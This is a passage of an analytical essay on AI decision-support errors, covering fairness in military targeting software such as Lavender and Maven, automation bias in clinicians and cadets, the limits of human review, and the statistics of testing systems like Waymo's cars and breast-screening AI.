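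Suppose that every flag in East and West leads to a strike. With equal precision in both, the army kills 5% of East's civilians and 1.1% of West's. It could equalise these rates by using less accurate software in West, which would flag the same 80 fighters but lead the army to kill 75 more civilians. The system would then pass the test of equal error rates, but nobody in East would be safer. The army owes it to each civilian not to attack them, so killing more civilians in West does not lessen the wrong done to those killed in East.

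Unequal error rates can still add a wrong of their own. An army's software might keep mistaking one religious minority's gatherings for military meetings. If the army knows this and leaves the fault alone, though it promptly fixed a similar fault that affected the majority, it is tolerating a risk to the minority that it would not accept for others. Members of the minority then have a complaint that other civilians do not, even if no strike ever hits them.

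A gap in rates does not prove neglect of this kind. An army that uses calibrated scores and a single threshold demands the same certainty before it attacks anyone, yet civilians who live among many fighters will usually be wrongly flagged more often. They can fairly object that they did not choose their neighbours. But if the army lowered the threshold in West to equalise the rates, it would kill people there on weaker evidence.

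The army could instead check more carefully in East. To match West's 1.1% and still find 320 fighters, it would have to cut the wrong flags there from 80 to 17, which would raise precision from 80% to 95%. The system would then fail the test of equal precision, since a flag would be more reliable in East than in West. But no one seems to have grounds for complaint, because West's civilians would be no worse off. In war, then, comparing groups is useful mainly for finding where more care is needed.

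Lavender is a real example of uneven protection. Officers checked that each target was male, which could spare a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a man marked by mistake. Removing the check would have made the treatment of men and women more equal only by putting more women in danger. A second check, on whether the man was a fighter, would have narrowed the gap by protecting men.

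### Whether the ban on discrimination covers targeting

International humanitarian law forbids "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex. Bruun and Bo write that this ban clearly protects people who are in the power of a party to the conflict, such as prisoners. It is less clear whether the ban also governs the choice of targets, though some commentators think it does.

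Treaty wording gives the narrow view some support. Article 75 of Additional Protocol I, which lists the forbidden grounds of discrimination, covers people in the power of a party to the conflict, and a man on a drone operator's screen is not obviously in anyone's power. In Article 3, common to the four Geneva Conventions, the ban on discrimination applies to the humane treatment of people taking no active part in the fighting. A ban on discriminatory targeting is also arguably unnecessary, because the law already prohibits attacks on civilians of any religion or race.

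Rule 88 of the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law can be read to support the broader view, since it prohibits adverse distinction in the application of humanitarian law generally. That law includes the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm and take precautions. On this reading, an army that applies these duties more carefully to one ethnic group than to another breaks the rule, even if each attack would be lawful on its own.

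The dispute matters less than it might seem. Suppose an army assigns an analyst who speaks the local language to review every target in one ethnic group's districts but not in another's. Under the broad reading, that may be unlawful discrimination. Under the narrow one, the army must still do everything feasible to verify each target, and its reviews in some districts are good evidence that it could have done them in the others. Bruun and Bo also suggest that the duty of constant care arguably requires armies to consider the diversity of a civilian population, so that every group receives equal protection. That would secure much of what the broad reading offers, even if the dispute remains unsettled.

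The readings can give different results when an army does all that the law requires for everyone and then does more for one group, perhaps because that group's leaders are allies. Only the broad reading could make this unlawful. Even then, a court would have to decide whether the difference counts as adverse, since the law itself requires special care for some people, such as children and the wounded. It would also have to decide whether an unintended difference counts, such as one that arises because the software had better data on one group. An army that lost such a case could comply by withdrawing the extra checks, which would make the favoured civilians less safe without making the others safer.

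## Whether human review catches the errors

Hospitals and armies usually respond to worries about faulty software by having a person check the output before anyone acts on it. According to Dorsey, people often consider errors in decision-support systems non-critical because they presume that human oversight can correct them. Reviewers can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject output they should accept.

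If a database lists a clinic as an ammunition store and software recommends striking it, the analyst who has to approve the strike can catch the error only if she has a source other than the database, such as a recent image, and the time to look at it. She also needs the authority to refuse, and commanders have to heed her objection. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly bypassed database warnings. She also needs some sign that this target deserves a closer look, because she can't investigate hundreds of targets equally well.

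The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, suggests that the effect may depend on the task. But one officer reported spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, which is too little time to consult a second source.

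### When the reviewer and the machine share a record

Suppose software flags 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly, and each reviewer catches 80% of the errors that they have the information to catch. A share *k* of the errors comes from a faulty record that the reviewers also rely on, so they catch none of those. If the reviewers otherwise work independently, the number of wrong targets left after *n* reviews is

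100 × [*k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.2<sup>*n*</sup>]

| Errors that come from the shared record | Wrong targets left after one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4 |
| Half | 60 | 52 |
| Nine in ten | 92 | 90 |

The second reviewer removes another 16 wrong targets when there is no shared record, but only about two when nine in ten errors come from the shared record.

A shared record can also make the analyst too confident. Suppose she first thinks a building is equally likely to be military or civilian, and the database entry raises the odds to 4 to 1 that it is military, or 80%. The software also puts the odds at 4 to 1. If she treats its output as separate evidence, she will multiply the two and get 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the software relied on the same entry, she should still be at 80%. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial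 Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists make this kind of mistake, treating the AI's predictions and their own information as statistically independent.

People and machines can also make the same error because a case is hard. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The reader's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 of the 120, but in 81 of those 93 the unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong. Only the other 12 changed from right to wrong, so the 93 matches overstate automation bias. Still, the unassisted diagnosis was right in at most 39 of the 120 cases, which means readers gave up a correct diagnosis at least three times in ten when they had one.

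Seeing the same AI output can make reviewers agree more often. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bone disease, a measure of agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the AI. Some of the increase may have come from radiologists making fewer mistakes. But a second opinion is a less useful check if both doctors have seen the same AI suggestion.

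### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

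People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people who knew a little more and 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Participants changed their answers more often in harder rounds and less often if they had done well during practice. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points.

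Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The curve shows who relies on AI but does not separate justified reliance from automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated the two. They gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

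Across all rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, which would make distrust far more common than over-reliance. These figures are probably inflated, because the analysis seems to count participants as rejecting advice when they were already right, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer. The paper says that it counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals are close to the expected number of rounds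 with any AI advice at all. Each cadet had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes about 519 rounds across all cadets. The paper counts 516. For the public, the same calculation gives about 1,580 rounds, and the paper counts 1,592. The result for wrong advice does not have this problem, because participants could switch to the AI's answer only if it differed from their own.

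Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI made the cadets more discerning, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the experiment had no group of untrained cadets. The cadets also took part in 2025, while the public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

### Doctors shown biased predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, directly tested how systematic errors in AI affect clinicians' diagnoses. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether patients were struggling to breathe because of pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Each clinician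 diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

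| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without a heatmap (percentage points) | With a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The biased model lowered their accuracy, and the heatmaps recovered 2.3 percentage points of that loss, a change that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Some heatmaps highlighted low bone density, a sign of age that has nothing to do with pneumonia, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

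These clinicians could read the X-ray and laboratory results for themselves, but the biased model still made them less accurate. The losses from the biased model were also much larger than the gains from the normal one. A hospital's model could have this kind of bias for a share *f* of patients and work normally for the rest. Without heatmaps, it would then lower overall accuracy if 11.3*f* exceeded 2.9(1 − *f*), or when *f* was above about 20%. Even below that share, patients in the affected group would be worse off.

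*Augmentation or erosion?*, by Dratsch and colleagues, reports larger losses in accuracy in a mammography experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

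Written explanations might work better than heatmaps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than its diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped doctors spot errors, but their data support this only weakly. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis about 30% of the time in either format. GPT-4 was also right more often when it gave its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%). The reasoning's advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for the model's accuracy, but a comparison limited to cases in which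 all formats were equally right or wrong found no significant effect.

When the advice was wrong, radiologists did worst with a third format, a list of five possible diagnoses. They adopted a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases, even though the list was supposed to make them consider alternatives.

The best evidence for showing reviewers how uncertain an AI recommendation is comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases using ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial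 tested both cues together, so the separate effect of the traffic light is unknown. If all the models had learned the same mistake, the light would probably have been green.

### When people reject correct advice

Military crews have both relied too heavily on automated systems and wrongly rejected their output. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which US Patriot missile crews relied by default on automated settings and the batteries misidentified aircraft, contributing to three deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

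In medicine, doctors can lose the benefit of an accurate model by disregarding its good advice. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, said in a talk reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* that the AI outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists at distinguishing patients with disease from those without. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that doctors examining the oesophagus disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

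Rejecting an AI's advice is therefore poor evidence that human review is working. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected 104 recommendations that differed from their first diagnosis, and their final answer was right in only 33 of those cases. In the study of children with brittle bones, most of the radiologists contradicted the AI 86 times and were right 76 times. Overruling the AI reduced accuracy in the first study and improved it in the second because the two systems differed in how often they were right.

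People seem more likely to over-rely on a system when they find the task difficult, have little experience or cannot easily check the answer. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more over-reliance (automation bias) when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People are more likely to distrust a system when they are confident in their own ability or have seen it fail.

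Better software may therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch, but it can still reduce the number that reviewers miss. If the software makes 100 errors and reviewers catch half, 50 remain. If improved software makes only 10 errors, and reviewers trust it so much that they catch just one, 9 remain.

### Whether commanders still exercise judgement

Dorsey argues that the speed and volume of AI-supported targeting can wear down a commander's ability to make the judgements the law requires. Legal scholars who share this concern describe several ways it could happen. A commander who receives a ranked list may not learn which options the software left out. A commander can also anchor on an early casualty estimate and adjust too little when new information arrives. Commanders who mostly approve recommendations may get out of practice at assessing targets themselves. Dorsey also warns that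 an algorithm could make a decision appear justified even though it breaks the law.

Militaries reply that people remain responsible for the decision, and that training and procedure can correct over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues treat automation bias mainly as a human failing, except where standing procedures require operators to follow a system uncritically. They also think early reports that checks on Lavender's targets lasted only seconds were probably wrong, and that commanders' rules on acceptable confidence mattered more. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias.

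Accountability may make reviewers more careful, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the factors that appear to affect automation bias. But a commander can be responsible for a strike without knowing that a database entry is out of date. The evidence on training is mixed. The cadets' results are encouraging, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those with access to flawed ChatGPT advice still scored significantly lower than those with access to error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

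An army can review a large number of targets carefully if it provides enough reviewers. At Maven's reported pace of 340 targets a day in Iran, spending half an hour on each would take 170 hours, or about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could finish in less than two hours. But armies also value this kind of software because it saves staff. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If an army uses all of that saving to cut staff and produce more targets, it gives up much of the time it could have spent on review.

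None of these experiments took place in combat. No participant had a superior demanding more targets, and no one died if a participant was wrong. Participants also had evidence in front of them that could expose a mistake, either a picture of an aircraft or a patient's X-ray. The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that people reliably use such evidence, but little basis for judging whether an analyst with only an outdated file would look for more. The aircraft experiments may also have made automation bias less likely, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas Maven's users see the software's yellow box first.

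An army could copy that part of the experiment by having analysts classify a target before they see the software's label. RSNA (2025), the Radiological Society of North America, reports a related proposal from Eric Topol and Rajpurkar to separate the roles of AI and radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI can be corrected, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both. In targeting, giving a case to the AI alone would remove the human check, but an army could require the analyst and the software to flag a target separately. If each wrongly flags 10% of civilians, and their errors are independent, both would flag only 1% of civilians. If each finds 80% of fighters, both would flag only 64% of them, so the army would miss more targets. The requirement would add little protection for civilians if the analyst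 and the software took their information from the same database.

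## What testing can establish

If people miss many of a system's errors, it matters how many errors the system makes to begin with. Developers and buyers try to measure this in advance by running the system on cases with known answers. A system that gets every test case right may still make errors in use, and the number of test cases limits how confident anyone can be that those errors are rare.

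### The rule of three

If a system errs with probability *p* on each case, the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers usually rule out any value of *p* that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. So if a system makes no errors in *n* cases, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a system errs less than once in 1,000 cases, they need about 3,000 cases without an error, and more if it makes any.

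| Errors during the test | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A system can meet the standard and still fail the test. One that errs on average once in 2,000 cases has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without an error. To have a good chance of passing, a developer needs either a system much better than the standard or a larger test that allows a few errors.

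Random tests must be far larger to establish how well a system works for small groups. If wheelchair users are 1% of pedestrians, a random sample of 3,000 pedestrians includes about 30 of them. If a detector finds all 3,000 people, the test has shown a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 overall, but only below about 1 in 10 for wheelchair users. A random sample would need about 300,000 pedestrians to include 3,000 wheelchair users. Recruiting 3,000 wheelchair users directly would be much cheaper, but testers can only do this for groups they have thought of.

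Testing requires even more patients when only some of them can produce the error. For example, only patients with sepsis can show how often a model misses it. If 5% of patients have sepsis, a hospital would need 6 million patients to get 3,000 sepsis cases in a group that makes up 1% of patients. With 60,000 patients, it would have about 30 such cases, and could at best show that the model misses fewer than one in ten sepsis cases in that group.

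Test results are informative only if the labels are correct, the cases are independent and the test conditions match those of use. If the system makes the same mistake as a test label, the test will not count it as an error. Even a sound result can become irrelevant if the cases the system meets in use differ from those in the test.

Testers can easily overlook that their cases are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 cases are video frames, 100 each of 30 people. If the detector misses someone in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. A common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of frames per person and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same person. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 275 independent cases, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

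### Failures too rare to wait for

Aviation engineers ran into these limits decades ago, because they wanted flight-control software with a failure probability as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of over a million years for a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

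Engineers might try to shorten testing by extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as they fix it. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

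Another approach is to run two separately written programs side by side. If each fails once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail only once in 100 million. But the programs may fail on the same difficult inputs, and testers can't rule this out without watching for joint failures, which is as hard as measuring such a low failure rate directly.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns in data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds frequent faults early, so the remaining ones are mostly rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.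 Strigini remains sceptical of claims about very rare accidents. In his slides for a 2025 workshop, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, he describes the expensive analyses behind such claims as "so often wrong".

Not every life-and-death system needs reliability of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately reliable robot could reduce risk because human surgeons make errors fairly often. The reported error rates of Lavender and Epic's sepsis model are at least one percent, so a few thousand well-chosen cases would be enough to measure them. Cars need reliability closer to that of aircraft, because even human drivers have few fatal crashes per mile.

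### What driverless cars have shown so far

In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die at the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 400 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had covered about 1.3 million miles.

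That fleet became Waymo, a taxi company whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have in five US metropolitan areas with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance on similar streets.

| Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
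| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |

The top row implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Even if Waymo's true average over that distance were nine crashes, the reduction would be about 84%. Waymo leaves out cases where it could not get the police report, but adding three serious crashes would lower the reduction only to about 90%.

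Human crash rates are less certain because many drivers never report their crashes. Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. But in an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so newer vehicles do not explain the difference.

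In January 2026, Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open. There is now better independent evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The second figure depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

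The injury result has also been stable as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study that found an 80% reduction after 7.1 million miles. Waymo's cars very likely injure people less often than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. The same cannot be assumed of its competitors, since IIHS notes that they don't publish their driverless mileage.

The effect on deaths is less certain. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and does not report them separately. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. These figures are rough guides because the national death rate includes freeways and rural roads.

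But a large improvement is easier to demonstrate than a small one. If driverless cars reduced deaths by 80%, a test of 578 million miles would have about an 87% chance of showing that they were safer than the 2013 average. Quartz (2026) puts Waymo's total up to March at just over 220 million miles, so the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, it would reach 578 million around the end of 2027. Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody could test-drive that far before putting the cars on the road, but a large fleet can collect the evidence afterwards, while the public shares the risk.

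The averages may also hide problems for particular groups. Street-image detectors missed children much more often than adults, and Waymo's published comparison does not separate pedestrians by age. Its cars had 7 pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 93. If a tenth of those 93 involved children, human drivers would have had about 9 crashes that injured children. Waymo's 7 crashes could include no children, which would be an excellent result, or mostly children, which would mean its cars were little safer for children than human drivers.

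These comparisons exclude freeways. California banned Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November 2026 after cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. In one incident, three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so the incident would not appear in the injury statistics even if they covered freeways. Dangerous behaviour may be visible long before it causes enough crashes to show up in the statistics.

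### A randomised trial in breast screening

Waymo has to adjust its benchmark for differences in streets and reporting. Medical researchers can avoid much of this adjustment by assigning patients to groups at random, so the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured.

A Swedish trial tested AI with about 106,000 women who attended breast screening. In one group, radiologists used AI to help read the mammograms, and in the other, two radiologists read them without it. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, with no more false alarms. Earlier results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

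Radiologists worked with the AI during the trial, so the result includes the effect of any tendency to over-rely on it or ignore it. A test of the software alone could not measure that effect. The researchers also measured what each method had missed by counting the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings.

Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that chance could explain. If the two groups were the same size, the published percentages imply roughly the following for every 100 such cancers in the group without AI.

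| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 282 | 363 |
| Diagnosed between screenings | 100 | 88 |

AI screening found about 81 more cancers, but only 12 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. Some of the others would probably have been found at a later screening, and some may have been growing too slowly to ever harm the woman. The trial is strong evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' work without making screening less accurate, but it does not establish that fewer women will die.

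The trial also cannot establish that small groups benefit equally. Suppose a minority makes up 1% of the women, or about 530 in each half of the trial, and 7 women in 1,000 have cancer. Each half would include about four minority women with cancer, and missing one more of them would lower sensitivity by 25 percentage points. A trial large enough to measure the average effect well can therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the AI works for that minority.

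### Why targeting is harder to test

The hard part of measuring targeting software's error rate is finding out which targets were wrong. An army could easily collect enough cases. If the software is wrong about 10% of the time, a random sample of about 860 targets would be enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. At Maven's reported pace in Iran, that is less than three days of strikes.

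On a test range, the testers know which vehicle is a missile launcher because they put it there. They can vary the distance, weather and camouflage, and measure how often the software finds it. This works fairly well for tanks and ships. But a range has no residents, so it can't reproduce the calls, journeys and friendships that software like Lavender uses to classify a man as a fighter. Those exist in a real city, but there is no agreed record of who is a civilian there. The check on Lavender measured whether the men it identified were affiliated with Hamas, which didn't establish whether they belonged to its military wing.

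Armies also learn little about the people their software does not flag. A cancer that a radiologist misses will often cause symptoms later, but a fighter whom the software misses may never come to the army's attention. Without those cases, nobody can calculate the software's sensitivity, which is the share of actual fighters it flags.

Conditions in war may also change before a test is finished. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) point out that new uniforms or a new legal definition can make test data out of date, though they offer no measurements. For example, if an army widens its definition of a fighter, some people labelled as non-fighters in its old test data will now count as fighters.

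An army could not ethically choose whom to attack at random, but it could randomly assign half of its analysts to see the software's recommendations when they review proposed targets. A separate team with more time and additional sources would then judge each target. Comparing the analysts' decisions with that team's judgments would show whether the software makes analysts more or less accurate by the team's standard. It would not reveal errors that the analysts and the team share.

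### Simulation, red teams and synthetic data

Simulation lets engineers test situations that are too rare or dangerous for real-world testing. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

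These results support the idea that the cars could prevent deaths, but the sample consists entirely of crashes that human drivers had. It leaves out crashes that only a machine would cause, for instance by driving into a closed construction zone. To estimate an overall failure rate, engineers need to know how often each kind of situation occurs as well as how often the software fails in it:

overall failure rate = sum over situations of (how often it occurs × how often the system fails in it)

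Simulation can help estimate the failure rate in each situation, provided the simulated cars and people behave realistically. Estimating how often each situation occurs requires real-world data. The overall estimate, which is a sum over these situations, omits any that the engineers did not think of.

A red team is a group that tries to make a system fail, for example by putting patterned patches on a truck until a detector mistakes it for a bus. If they succeed, they have proved that the weakness exists, which a random test of 3,000 ordinary trucks might never do. They have not measured how often it would cause an error in normal use, but in war that may not matter much, because an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every truck. If the red team finds nothing, the system may be sound, or the team may have lacked the skill or time to find a weakness.

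Synthetic data are artificial examples, such as computer-generated pictures of wheelchair users crossing a road at night. They can fill gaps in training data and cheaply expose failures, and a failure on a realistic picture gives engineers good reason to investigate. But they are much weaker evidence of a low error rate. If a program creates 3,000 pictures by altering photographs of 30 people, the test still contains only 30 people. And if none of the program's source images show someone pushing an empty wheelchair, its pictures probably won't either. Passing a test on all 3,000 pictures is therefore only modest reassurance.

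### When an update changes the system

A test result applies to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempt to fix one fault may introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new one could be. Strictly, the count of error-free cases starts again from zero after each change. In practice, earlier results keep some value if the change is small and engineers repeat the old tests, but how much is a matter of judgement.

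Waymo's recall shows how hard it can be to confirm that even a narrow fix worked. After some of its cars drove past stopped school buses, Waymo updated the software and recalled 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to examine whether the update had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the new software.

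The incidents after the update show that the fault remained, but they don't prove that the update made no difference. If the fleet drove three times as far after the update as before it, and the update halved incidents per mile, 60% of the incidents would still come afterwards. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with stopped buses, without a violation, to show that its cars pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them.

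The freeway problem also continued after an attempt to correct it. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). California imposed its ban five months later and said the incursions had continued despite corrective action.

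Waymo's safety figures combine all its software versions. Waymo says that splitting the miles between versions would leave too few to draw firm conclusions, and that it evaluates each new version separately before release. Combining the versions is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's overall effect, but a bad update could go unnoticed in the total for some time. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes over its first 5 million miles, there would be about 3 more crashes than expected, in a total of more than 180.

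A system that is updated often can also pass a test by luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, on 3,000 new cases each. Any one version has about a 5% chance of making no errors, but the chance that at least one of the 20 makes none is about 64%. If the developer reports only that version, the result looks like evidence of a lower error rate. If the developer instead reuses the same test cases, the system gradually becomes adapted to them. Buyers can reduce both risks by keeping a set of cases that the developer never sees and asking how many earlier versions were tested.

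Epic now recommends that hospitals train a sepsis model on their own patients' data. Hospitals that do this end up with slightly different models, so testing one hospital's model provides only indirect evidence about another's.

### How the Pentagon tests AI

The US Department of Defense has separate procedures for testing performance, safety and cybersecurity, and for reviewing ethics. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, argues that this separation can leave gaps. For example, a cybersecurity team may look for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and both may miss that someone could mislead the robot's image recognition with a printed patch.

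The proposed remedy is an assurance case, a written argument in which a programme states what its system will do and within what limits, and gives the evidence for those claims. The programme would also have to plan how to keep that evidence current. The framework calls for repeated testing after the system enters service, since both the software and the conditions may change.

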